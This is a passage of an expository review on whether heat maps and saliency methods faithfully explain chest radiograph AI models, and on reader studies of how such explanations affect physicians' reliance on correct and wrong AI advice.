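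### Retraining the model and altering the image

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights because training starts from random values. Arun and colleagues trained such pairs and compared their heat maps, then did the same with networks of different designs. For pneumothorax, the average similarity between maps from two networks of the same design ranged from 0.18 with SmoothGrad to 0.64 with XRAI. For comparison, pairs of U-Net networks trained to outline the pneumothorax produced outlines with a similarity of 0.98. Between networks of different designs, no heat map method reached 0.5 on pneumothorax. Maps for pneumonia were more repeatable, and XRAI's similarity of 0.84 was slightly higher than the 0.80 for a network trained to draw boxes.

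Poor repeatability can be a practical problem for radiologists, who may have to relearn how to read a model's maps after a software update, even if the diagnoses are as accurate as before. But poor repeatability doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. One network may have learned to rely on the printed word and its twin on the lung, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that two models need not have the same explanation. High repeatability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a method that traced the ribs without using the model would score perfectly.

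Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept the model fixed and altered the image. They used adversarial images, made by an algorithm that searches for tiny pixel changes with a chosen effect. In one test the changes altered the prediction but left the map as unchanged as possible, and in another they altered the map but left the prediction alone. RSNA's *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* describes the PSC score as the Pearson correlation between the change in prediction and the change in map, which would be 1 if the two always changed together.

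On CheXpert, a collection of radiographs from Stanford, none of the seven methods scored above 0.25 when the prediction changed or above 0.12 when the map changed. For one network, altering the images reduced the AUC for an enlarged heart from 0.84 to 0.09, so the network ranked nearly every pair of patients in the wrong order. Yet the Grad-CAM maps from before and after the alteration had a similarity of 0.92. Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internal workings, and lowered its AUC by 8.6% without affecting the map. Two radiologists shown 270 pairs of radiographs identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

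These are worst cases that someone has to search for deliberately, and the correlation could be much higher for ordinary differences between patients. For gradient maps, a low correlation can also occur when the map is correct. In a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, the gradient is the same for every image, whatever the score. Large networks behave roughly like this for small changes to an image, so such a change can push the score across the threshold while the gradient stays nearly constant. The map then correctly describes how sensitive the model is to each pixel, but it cannot show that the diagnosis has changed, which the radiologist probably expected it to do.

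### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

To compare a map with an expert's outline, software first turns the map into a shape by marking every pixel above a threshold. The usual score is the intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area that the two shapes share by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = shared area / (outline + map − shared area)

Suppose the radiologist's outline covers 400 pixels, the map covers 900, and they share 300. The IoU is 300 / (400 + 900 − 300) = 0.3. The map covers three quarters of the outlined area, but two thirds of the map lies outside the outline. A stricter threshold might shrink the map to 400 pixels, with 250 of them inside the outline, which would raise the IoU to 0.45 without any change in the model or the attributions. Many studies therefore add the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's single highest pixel lies inside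 the outline. The hit rate needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure the rest of the map.

The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public set of outlines for CheXpert radiographs, compared radiologists with seven heat-map methods: Grad-CAM, its variants Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, a related method called DeepLIFT, and occlusion. It covered ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), an enlarged cardiomediastinum, edema, lung lesions, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. It left out pneumonia because physicians don't diagnose it from the image alone. The test set had 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. As a human benchmark, three others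 outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. These three knew which findings were present, so to keep the comparison fair, the study did not count the network's missed diagnoses against its maps.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, the design that CheXNet uses, was generally the best combination, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. Its IoU was significantly lower for five of the ten findings, and its hit rate was significantly lower for seven. The gap was largest for lung lesions, with an IoU 76.2% below the radiologists' and a hit rate 65.9% below. The network detected support devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, compared with a hit rate above 0.9 for the radiologists.

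For atelectasis and consolidation, the maps had a significantly higher IoU than the benchmark radiologists, by 128.1% for consolidation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark radiologists' outlines of consolidation overlapped poorly with those of their two colleagues, as expected for a hazy shadow without a clear edge. Even for cardiomegaly, where the experts agreed best, their IoU was 0.720. No map can be expected to match an outline exactly, because the outline is one expert's judgement of where a finding ends. On hit rate, which depends less on the edges, the maps did not score significantly higher than the radiologists for any finding.

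The size and shape of a finding explained much of the difference. The maps' IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from the most regular to the most irregular. The same features predicted how far the maps fell behind the radiologists. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which they gave as 14 by 14 cells, was the cause. On a radiograph 35 cm wide, a round nodule 1 cm across fills about 13% of such a cell, so a map that marked only the right cell would have an IoU of about 0.13.

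Conversely, a heat map can score well because the disease is usually in the same place. To control for this, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation images into one fixed picture and used it as the "heat map" for every patient. They scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which avoids choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of marked pixels inside the outline against the share of the outline that is marked, at every possible threshold.

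| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average outline on either collection. Every other method was worse at locating pneumonia than the average outline, which is the same for every patient. Studies that report overlap should include this control, especially for findings such as cardiomegaly, since the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal film.

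Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when the user wants to know where the disease is. This is good advice, but such a network can't explain a separate classifier's diagnosis. Its box shows where it found pneumonia, but the classifier may have relied on a word printed in the corner of the image.

### Poor overlap and its causes

In Arun's study, XRAI had the best overlap with expert outlines and the best repeatability, but its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. This is probably because XRAI takes its regions from the image, so its maps follow anatomical boundaries whatever the network does. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps of a network with random weights matched the radiologists' boxes better than its maps of the trained network. High overlap is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network.

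Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. The network that detected support devices almost perfectly produced heat maps whose peak usually missed the device. It may have relied on something else that accompanies tubes and pacemakers, in which case the maps correctly exposed a shortcut. Or it may have relied on the device itself, and Grad-CAM was too coarse to trace a thin tube. Both the network and the maps could also have been at fault. The CheXlocalize paper describes these possibilities and concludes that overlap alone cannot distinguish between them. Its main concern is that a hospital could reject a sound model because of a poor map.

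An auditor can often tell whether the map or the model is at fault by altering the image. If covering the tube lowers the score for support devices but covering the brightest part of the map does not, the map is at fault. If the reverse happens, the model is at fault. As with any occlusion test, the result can be confused by the fill used to cover an area or by duplicate evidence elsewhere in the image. Training a model on images with a planted hospital tag gives a cleaner test of the heat map method, because the researchers then have good reason to know what the model uses.

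### A transformer at three hospitals

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared a DenseNet-121 with a vision transformer. They trained both on NIH radiographs and tested them on radiographs from NIH, Stanford (CheXpert) and two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test for both models. Randomising only the final layer made the new maps almost uncorrelated with the originals (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer).

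The maps did much worse when compared with radiologists' outlines. On 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. As in the earlier work, the hit rate varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps scored 96.4% for cardiomegaly at NIH but 5.3% in Hanoi for pleural thickening, which is usually a thin rim at the edge of the lung.

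The convolutional network's hit rate at Stanford rose from 54.1% over all outlined findings to 68.7% over those it reported, while the transformer's fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. The transformer's poor result may be largely due to Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks. To compare methods, Chapagai and colleagues computed what they call anatomical enrichment, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 80% of the attribution falls on a chest that fills half the image, the enrichment is 1.6. For the transformer, enrichment from Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with enrichment from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62). The researchers did not try methods made for transformers, such as relevance propagation, which might do better.

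They also asked whether a plausible map makes a correct diagnosis more likely. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms. At NIH, enrichment separated correct reports from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, which is close to chance. The distance between the model's score and its threshold did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Enrichment was informative for the convolutional network in Hanoi (0.62). However, an error detector fitted at NIH, which combined enrichment with measures of the model's confidence, performed worse in Hanoi, probably because the mix of findings and errors differed between the hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues explain the general failure by pointing out that a confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding.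 Their measure is crude, since a map that colours the wrong lung scores as well as one that colours the correct lung, and a finer measure could be more informative.

On this evidence, the move to transformers has not made heat maps more reliable, and Grad-CAM has become less reliable. Both networks started from weights learned on everyday photographs and were then trained on NIH films, so the results may not hold for medical foundation models, which are large networks trained on a very broad collection of medical images for reuse in many tasks. Caution about heat maps is widespread. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from 2026, warns that they can be unstable and sensitive to how software prepares the image, and advises against treating them as proof that a model is safe.

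### An attention head that favours corner text

Ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see whether the output changes, can also test an attention map. Muhumuza and Kalenzi used it in October 2026 on the attention head that put a third of its attention on one patch of printed text. They wanted to know how common this behaviour was and whether it affected the diagnosis.

They compared the head's average attention to a square of nine patches in the top left corner with its attention to 36 patches in the centre, and counted the image as spurious if the corner received more than twice as much. The head favoured the corner in 123 of 200 chest radiographs, or 62%. In those images the corner received on average 57.5 times as much attention as the centre, compared with 0.77 times in the other 77 images. Strong local contrast predicted this behaviour, as one would expect if the head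 responds to lettering, but bright corners did not. The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 NIH images, and two other transformers had heads that did so in 88% and 80% of the original images.

When the researchers replaced the text with surrounding texture (inpainting), attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images where the head's attention had favoured the corner, and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. This is good evidence that the text draws the head's attention. But a plain grey patch draws it too, so the head probably detects contrast in the corner rather than words.

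Ablating the head in a diagnostic model, however, changed about 5% of diagnoses whether or not the head had favoured the corner (p = 0.340; a difference conventionally counts as real below 0.05). In a second diagnostic model, only one diagnosis in 200 changed. Ablating three heads together changed about 10%, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.532). The researchers take this as confirmation that the network stores the text redundantly, and conclude that tests of a model's output cannot detect such a shortcut. The results also fit the rival explanation that the diagnosis hardly depends on the text.

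Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that ablating three heads rules out a weak signal, because inpainting had already shown that the signal was present. But inpainting showed only that the text affects the head's attention, not whether it affects the diagnosis. They also chose the other two heads for their narrowly focused attention, without showing that either responded to text. No patch received more than about 9% of these heads' attention, so switching them off may have removed nothing related to the corner.

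The origin of the head also favours the rival reading. Training on everyday photographs had already produced it, so it can't have begun as a shortcut for disease. It persisted after further training on chest radiographs, with 121 of the 123 images still counted as spurious. The researchers suggest that training preserved the behaviour because the text helps to predict the label, but they did not show that it does in their images. Training on 200 images may also have been too little to remove a harmless behaviour. The rise they mention in the spurious rate, from 61.5% to 62.5%, amounts to two images.

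Redundant storage remains possible, because transformers often carry the same information in several heads and a non-significant result in 200 images is weak evidence of no effect. The 5% corresponds to a changed diagnosis in 6 of the 123 images with corner attention and 4 of the other 77. If 12 of the 123 diagnoses had changed instead of 6, the difference between the two proportions would still not have been significant. Even proof of redundant storage would not establish a shortcut, because a network can store information that it does not use for its diagnosis.

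Running the diagnostic models on radiographs with the text inpainted over could largely settle the question, because this removes the text for every head at once. If a model's scores change more than they do after inpainting a similar patch without text, its diagnosis depends on the text, and redundancy would explain why ablation missed it. If they don't, the model probably ignores the text on these images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already inpainted all 200 radiographs, but they report only the effect on attention. Until someone runs this test, the rival reading is better supported, since it explains the same results with fewer assumptions.

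## What a radiologist can and cannot check from a heat map

A faithful heat map next to a score of 0.75 shows a radiologist where in the image the evidence for that score lies, but not what the model detected there or why it counts as disease. The location is most of what the radiologist needs for a single small nodule, but not for many common findings on a chest radiograph.

### Four findings on a chest radiograph

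Radiologists usually judge cardiomegaly by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. In adults, a ratio above 0.5 usually means the heart is enlarged. A heart 16 cm wide has a ratio of 0.53 in a chest 30 cm wide, but a normal ratio of 0.47 in a chest 34 cm wide. A heat map for cardiomegaly will typically cover the heart in both patients. The size of the coloured area does not help to tell them apart either, because the first patient's heart exceeds the limit by only 1 cm, a fifth of the width of a cell in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid.

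The map also does not show how the model arrived at its score. The model may have learned to compare the heart's width with the chest's, or it may respond to the heart's absolute width or to a pacemaker lead, which lies over the heart and is more common in people with heart disease. A model that used the ratio would also depend on the inner edges of the ribcage. A faithful map might therefore show some colour there, which a radiologist who expected it only over the heart could mistake for an error. Measuring the ratio is quicker and safer. The *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* distinguishes outputs that a physician can verify by eye, such as the outline of an organ, from diagnoses, which need much more explanation. Nobody can measure the heart from a heat map, even one that looks like an outline.

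Pulmonary oedema, fluid in the lung tissue, is diffuse. Radiologists recognise it from a combination of signs, including haze in both lungs, blurred vessels and thin lines near the lung edges. A faithful map may colour most of both lungs, but widespread pneumonia, or a film taken before the patient had breathed in fully, could produce the same map. Display software can also make a diffuse disease look like one or two patches. If 30 of the 49 cells in a Grad-CAM grid contribute almost equally to the score, and the software marks only the top 5% of pixels, it will colour an area of about two and a half cells.

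A normal study has no abnormality for a heat map to mark. A radiologist reports clear lungs after searching the whole film, but most heat maps show only what raised a score. The map is therefore blank both for a clear lung and for a lung with a nodule that the model missed, so the radiologist can't use it to tell a correct negative from a miss. If the colours are rescaled for each image, even a clear lung may have a red patch. A map of the regions that counted against a finding is more informative, but highlighted normal markings at the base of the lung do not prove that the model would have detected a nodule at the top.

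In pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall lets the lung collapse. Physicians often treat it with a drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to remove the air. The drain is on the same side as the collapse and often within a few centimetres of it, so a map that colours the correct part of the chest is equally consistent with a model that detected the edge of the collapsed lung and one that detected the drain. Some models have relied on drains, and such a model would tend to miss the patients who still need one. A radiologist can see whether the coloured area contains a drain. If it doesn't, a drain there can't explain the score. If it does, the map can't show whether the model used the drain or the lung edge, and an auditor has to cover the drain in the image and run the model again.

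### The argument of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a general case against relying on explanations such as heat maps for individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), summarise that paper's conclusion as follows: explanation methods can help people understand a model in general, but not decide whether a particular output is sensible. Two reviews, *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), make similar arguments and supply the intermediate steps.

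1. The map identifies a region of the image. It doesn't identify what in that region affected the output, which could be an abnormality, a shape or a technical detail of the image.
2. A single pixel has no medical meaning. Only patterns of pixels do, and the viewer has no access to the patterns that the model has learned.
3. The viewer therefore has to decide what the map means.
4. People tend to decide in the model's favour. They assume that it used the feature they would have used themselves, which is a form of confirmation bias.
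5. When a viewer concludes that the output makes sense for this patient, the conclusion rests on the viewer's own intuition and not on the map.

The argument applies even to a perfectly faithful map, so better tests of faithfulness won't answer it. A radiologist who resisted the bias towards a favourable interpretation would still not know whether the model had detected the lung edge or the drain. The bias does make the resulting mistakes predictable, because radiologists will tend to trust the model too much. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the heat map increased their confidence "because I can see what it saw", which is the inference that the argument rules out. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues called the false impression of understanding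 the model better "ersatz understanding".

The argument matters less in practice when the coloured region contains only one plausible candidate, such as an isolated nodule in an otherwise clear lung. The model could still have relied on a texture that no human would notice, but the radiologist can at least examine the nodule.

### Second looks and gross errors

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in healthcare, but they concede that when a map highlights a kidney, we cannot be sure that the model recognised the kidney rather than something else in the same place. Their counterexample comes from patient records, where an explanation might pick out body mass index and blood glucose. A physician knows what both numbers mean and can judge whether they are relevant. This is a good defence of explanations for software that reads records, but it doesn't help a radiologist with a heat map.

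They also argue that bias is a reason to train users rather than give up on explanations, just as the widespread misuse of p-values is no reason to abandon significance testing. Training could teach radiologists not to assume that a heat map shows why the model reached its output. But it couldn't tell them the model's reason, so well-trained radiologists would only draw fewer conclusions from the same map.

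Their better reply is that physicians rarely rely on one piece of information. They already weigh conflicting results, such as a lesion on a CT scan that looks like an infection in a patient whose blood tests show no sign of one, and they can weigh an explanation in the same way. A physician who notices something odd in a single patient can also report it, and others can then investigate the model across many patients. This answers part of the objection, because individual heat maps can prompt the kind of general investigation that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

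A radiologist may not need to know why the model marked a region. If a map draws attention to a nodule that the radiologist had overlooked, they can judge it directly, whatever the model detected there. For this, the map must locate the finding well. On 912 CT images of the lungs, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of tumours, and a hit rate of 0.91. The few lesions that the maps missed or marked too weakly were typically smaller than 3 mm, or faint and near the edge of the lung. Radiologists are also most likely to overlook these lesions, so the benefit of a second look may be smaller than the averages suggest.

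Heat maps can also expose gross errors. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* recommends viewing them "merely as a sanity check to confirm the location", and Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinics already used them for quality assurance of software that reads chest radiographs. If a pneumonia map highlights the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film, the radiologist has reason to be suspicious of the model without knowing anything else about it.

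### Colour on and off the anatomy

This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a heat map falling outside the relevant anatomy is a warning of a shortcut, but a map falling on that anatomy doesn't rule one out. A made-up example shows how much each result should change a radiologist's suspicion of a shortcut. Suppose a model reports pneumonia in 1,000 patients and 100 of these reports depend on a shortcut. The map falls mostly outside the lungs in 40% of the shortcut cases, because some shortcuts are in the corner of the film and others are in the chest. It also falls mostly outside the lungs in 10% of the other cases, because the map's grid is coarse or the model used a legitimate feature nearby.

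| | Map off the lungs | Map on the lungs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report depends on a shortcut | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Report does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Before seeing the map, the radiologist should put the chance of a shortcut at 10%. That chance rises to 31% (40 in 130) if the map is off the lungs and falls only to 7% (60 in 870) if it is on them. The rule therefore holds in this example, though most of the warnings are false. A warning justifies looking more closely at the image but not rejecting the diagnosis.

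The result also depends on where the shortcut is. If every shortcut were inside the chest, and the map highlighted areas outside the lungs in 10% of cases, with or without a shortcut, the chance of a shortcut would stay at 10% whatever the map showed. This concern is realistic because Borra and colleagues list surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the features that heat maps pick up, and several of these lie on the patient's body. They warn that a map can hide a model's weaknesses when it agrees with clinical intuition. Chapagai and colleagues' results for real diagnoses are consistent with this, since at NIH the share of the map that fell on the chest barely distinguished correct reports from false alarms.

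"Off the anatomy" also needs a definition for each finding. For cardiomegaly, the relevant anatomy includes the edges of the ribcage as well as the heart. A normal study has no obvious place where the colour should be, so the rule can't be applied.

### What radiologists say they want

Radiologists interviewed in recent studies differ in how much explanation they want beyond the location of a finding. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust*, a study of software for chest radiographs, radiologists named the heat map and the confidence level of each finding as the most essential information. Some also wanted to know how the software reached its conclusion and what type of lesion it found, such as a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. A heat map could look the same for both, but a calcified nodule is much more likely to be harmless.

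Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had experience with AI. All 18 mentioned saving time as a key factor and 17 mentioned accuracy and reliability, but only nine mentioned transparency. By this they meant knowing who built the software and how, how it reaches its conclusions, and what might make it malfunction. Most did not want full technical details. They compared AI to an MRI scanner, whose physics they understand well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. Nine also wanted to know which patients the training data came from, which no heat map can show. The counts show only how many people in a small group of volunteers raised each topic, so they are weak evidence of how much each factor matters to radiologists in general.

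Studies of more specific tasks suggest that an explanation should resemble the radiologist's own reasoning or report. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared explanations for software that stages cancer by the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. One type helped users verify individual lesions but was too shallow to justify the stage. Users trusted another type most because it followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, four radiologists favoured text explanations, which matched how they report findings, region by region. Accurate location also matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, ten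 radiologists rated every heat-map method poorly for prostate MRI, mainly because the maps put the lesions in the wrong place.

Evidence from other specialties is similar but less directly relevant. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five ways of explaining software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. A map of the model's certainty had the highest average satisfaction score (4.18) and a heat map of important regions the lowest (3.62). The surgeons did not rank the heat map significantly above outlines with no explanation. One complained that it showed which regions influenced the model but not how certain the model was. The researchers drew all the displays by hand on a single still image, so the surgeons were judging the idea of each explanation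 and not its accuracy. In the dementia study, two neurologists asked for no more than three to five key facts.

The wording of a survey can also overstate the demand for explanations. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* showed physicians from several specialties an example Grad-CAM map for a brain tumour, then asked whether explainability would build their confidence and make them more comfortable with AI. This measures how reassuring they find the idea, not whether they could use the map to find a mistake. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, argue that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and its users, so developers have to test it with those users. Self-reports are a poor substitute for such tests. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists, again another specialty,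 who often overestimated how well they understood the explanations they saw. Clinicians may therefore rate a heat map as clear partly because they read into it a reason that it doesn't give.

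## How explanations change physicians' diagnoses

A physician can find an explanation clear and still diagnose no better with it, so researchers have to measure the diagnoses themselves. They do this in reader studies, in which physicians diagnose cases with and without a given form of help. The main danger is over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, though physicians can also reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance. In the trials so far, explanations have often made physicians more willing to agree with the AI, but there is little evidence that they help physicians notice its mistakes.

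### How to judge a reader study

A reader study of explanations needs a group that receives the AI's advice without an explanation, because otherwise any improvement might come from the advice alone. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The heat map added only 0.8 points of the six-point gain. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed in response to explanations, 31% were wrong.

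A study of how explanations affect physicians' diagnoses has to include some wrong AI advice. Suppose physicians accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, and a heat map raises both rates by five percentage points. The heat map makes them more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. If all the advice in the study is correct, their accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. If 70% is correct, it rises from 74% to 76%, counting every rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer. If half is correct, it stays at 70%. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of correct advice the researchers chose, so a useful study reports accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice.

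*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used 50 knee radiographs on which the model was right 35 times, raised seven false alarms and missed eight cases. The researchers chose this mix of right and wrong answers because, they argue, they could hardly have observed over-reliance with a nearly perfect model, and readers would have dismissed a very poor one. This is sensible, but a good commercial product should be wrong much less than 30% of the time. Such a study can show how physicians respond to a wrong answer, but not how often that response would harm a patient.

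It also matters whether a model computed the explanations or experts drew them. An expert's box around a pneumonia is plausible by design, and it can't be faithful or unfaithful because it doesn't represent any model's computation. A trial with expert-drawn boxes estimates what a very good explanation might achieve, but it doesn't test Grad-CAM, whose maps often miss the lesion.

Finally, studies should measure diagnoses rather than opinions. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists wrote reports with either a list of predicted findings or the model's full reasoning. The researchers compared the two by reporting time and the radiologists' ratings. The radiologists rated, for example, whether they agreed that the AI had not biased them towards incorrect conclusions, but a radiologist whom it had biased would not be able to tell. The ten radiologists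 in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* were more willing to adopt software with any of three kinds of explanation than software with none, but this does not show that they staged cancers more accurately.

### The pull of wrong advice

Radiologists often follow wrong advice, even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped,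 but very experienced readers still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

Radiologists seem less worried than these numbers warrant. Seven of the 18 whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed mentioned the danger of depending too much on AI, but they typically described it as a future problem. One radiologist expected that looking for the software's mistakes would instead keep them alert. An explanation ought to support that alertness by giving the physician something to check.

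### Marks on the film

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians eight chest radiographs, each with a written diagnosis labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Some radiographs also had an annotation showing where the disease was. The researchers had to exclude two cases from the analysis, a normal radiograph with nothing to annotate and one that lost its annotation through a technical fault. On the other six, the annotation raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66 points (p = 0.042). Radiologists were 3.41 points more accurate with the annotation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.120).

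All the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians agree with it would have improved their scores. Physicians also did better when the same advice was labeled as coming from an AI, by 4.22 points for non-radiologists and 3.15 for radiologists, although neither difference was significant within its group. That label carries no information about the patient's lungs. This design can't show whether the annotation helped physicians find the abnormality or made the advice more persuasive, as the label did.

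In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and several other institutions published a trial that included wrong advice. The 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training, each read eight chest radiographs with help from "ChestAId", a fictitious program they believed was real. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, assigned at random. One group saw a box around the suspicious area, which the researchers called a local explanation. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's radiograph, which they called a global explanation.

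| | Box on the film | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

With correct advice, the box was clearly better than the comparison image. With wrong advice, about three quarters of the diagnoses were incorrect in both groups, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. When ChestAId wrongly reported pneumonia on one normal film, 11 of 28 physicians with a comparison image still gave the right diagnosis, against 6 of 28 with a box. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they illustrate the worry that a box makes an invented finding look real.

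The researchers explained their results with a measure they called simple trust, which is how closely the physician's final diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the seconds spent on the advice. Roughly, a physician who adopts the advice completely scores 10 after 10 seconds and 4 after 25 seconds, while one who disagrees completely after 10 seconds scores −10. Physicians showed higher simple trust with the box than with the comparison image, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers read this as "reliance without verification" and warned that boxes could reinforce errors.

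The measure is clever, but how quickly physicians answer is a poor sign of whether they checked the advice. Looking at one boxed area takes less time than comparing two chest films, however carefully physicians do either. Physicians in the two groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was wrong, so their simple trust may have differed mainly because the box was quicker to use. Recording where physicians looked before they answered would better show whether they checked.

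Two other limits of the trial were that three radiologists drew or chose all the explanations and that no group received advice without an explanation. Without such a group, the results can't show whether the box helped or the comparison image did harm. The effects also varied with the confidence that ChestAId displayed, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, the box helped non-radiologists only when that confidence was high and radiologists only when it was low. However, the researchers had also made the boxes more precise at high confidence, so the effect of the percentage can't be separated from the effect of the box's precision. The type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy, but neither it nor the displayed confidence significantly affected how useful they found the advice.

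### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether a heat map lets clinicians recognize a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. As The Hospitalist reports, each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

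The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its network had learned to predict age, and the heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Highlighting outside the relevant anatomy can warn clinicians that a model is using a shortcut. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

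The clinicians mostly did not. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition, against 73% without AI:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps reduced that drop by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the drop came from lower specificity.

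This is the most important result for anyone planning to rely on physicians as a safeguard. The maps appear to have been faithful, and the flaw was as visible as such flaws get, so the maps did not cause the failure. Many real shortcuts, such as a chest drain beside a collapsed lung, are harder to recognise on a map.

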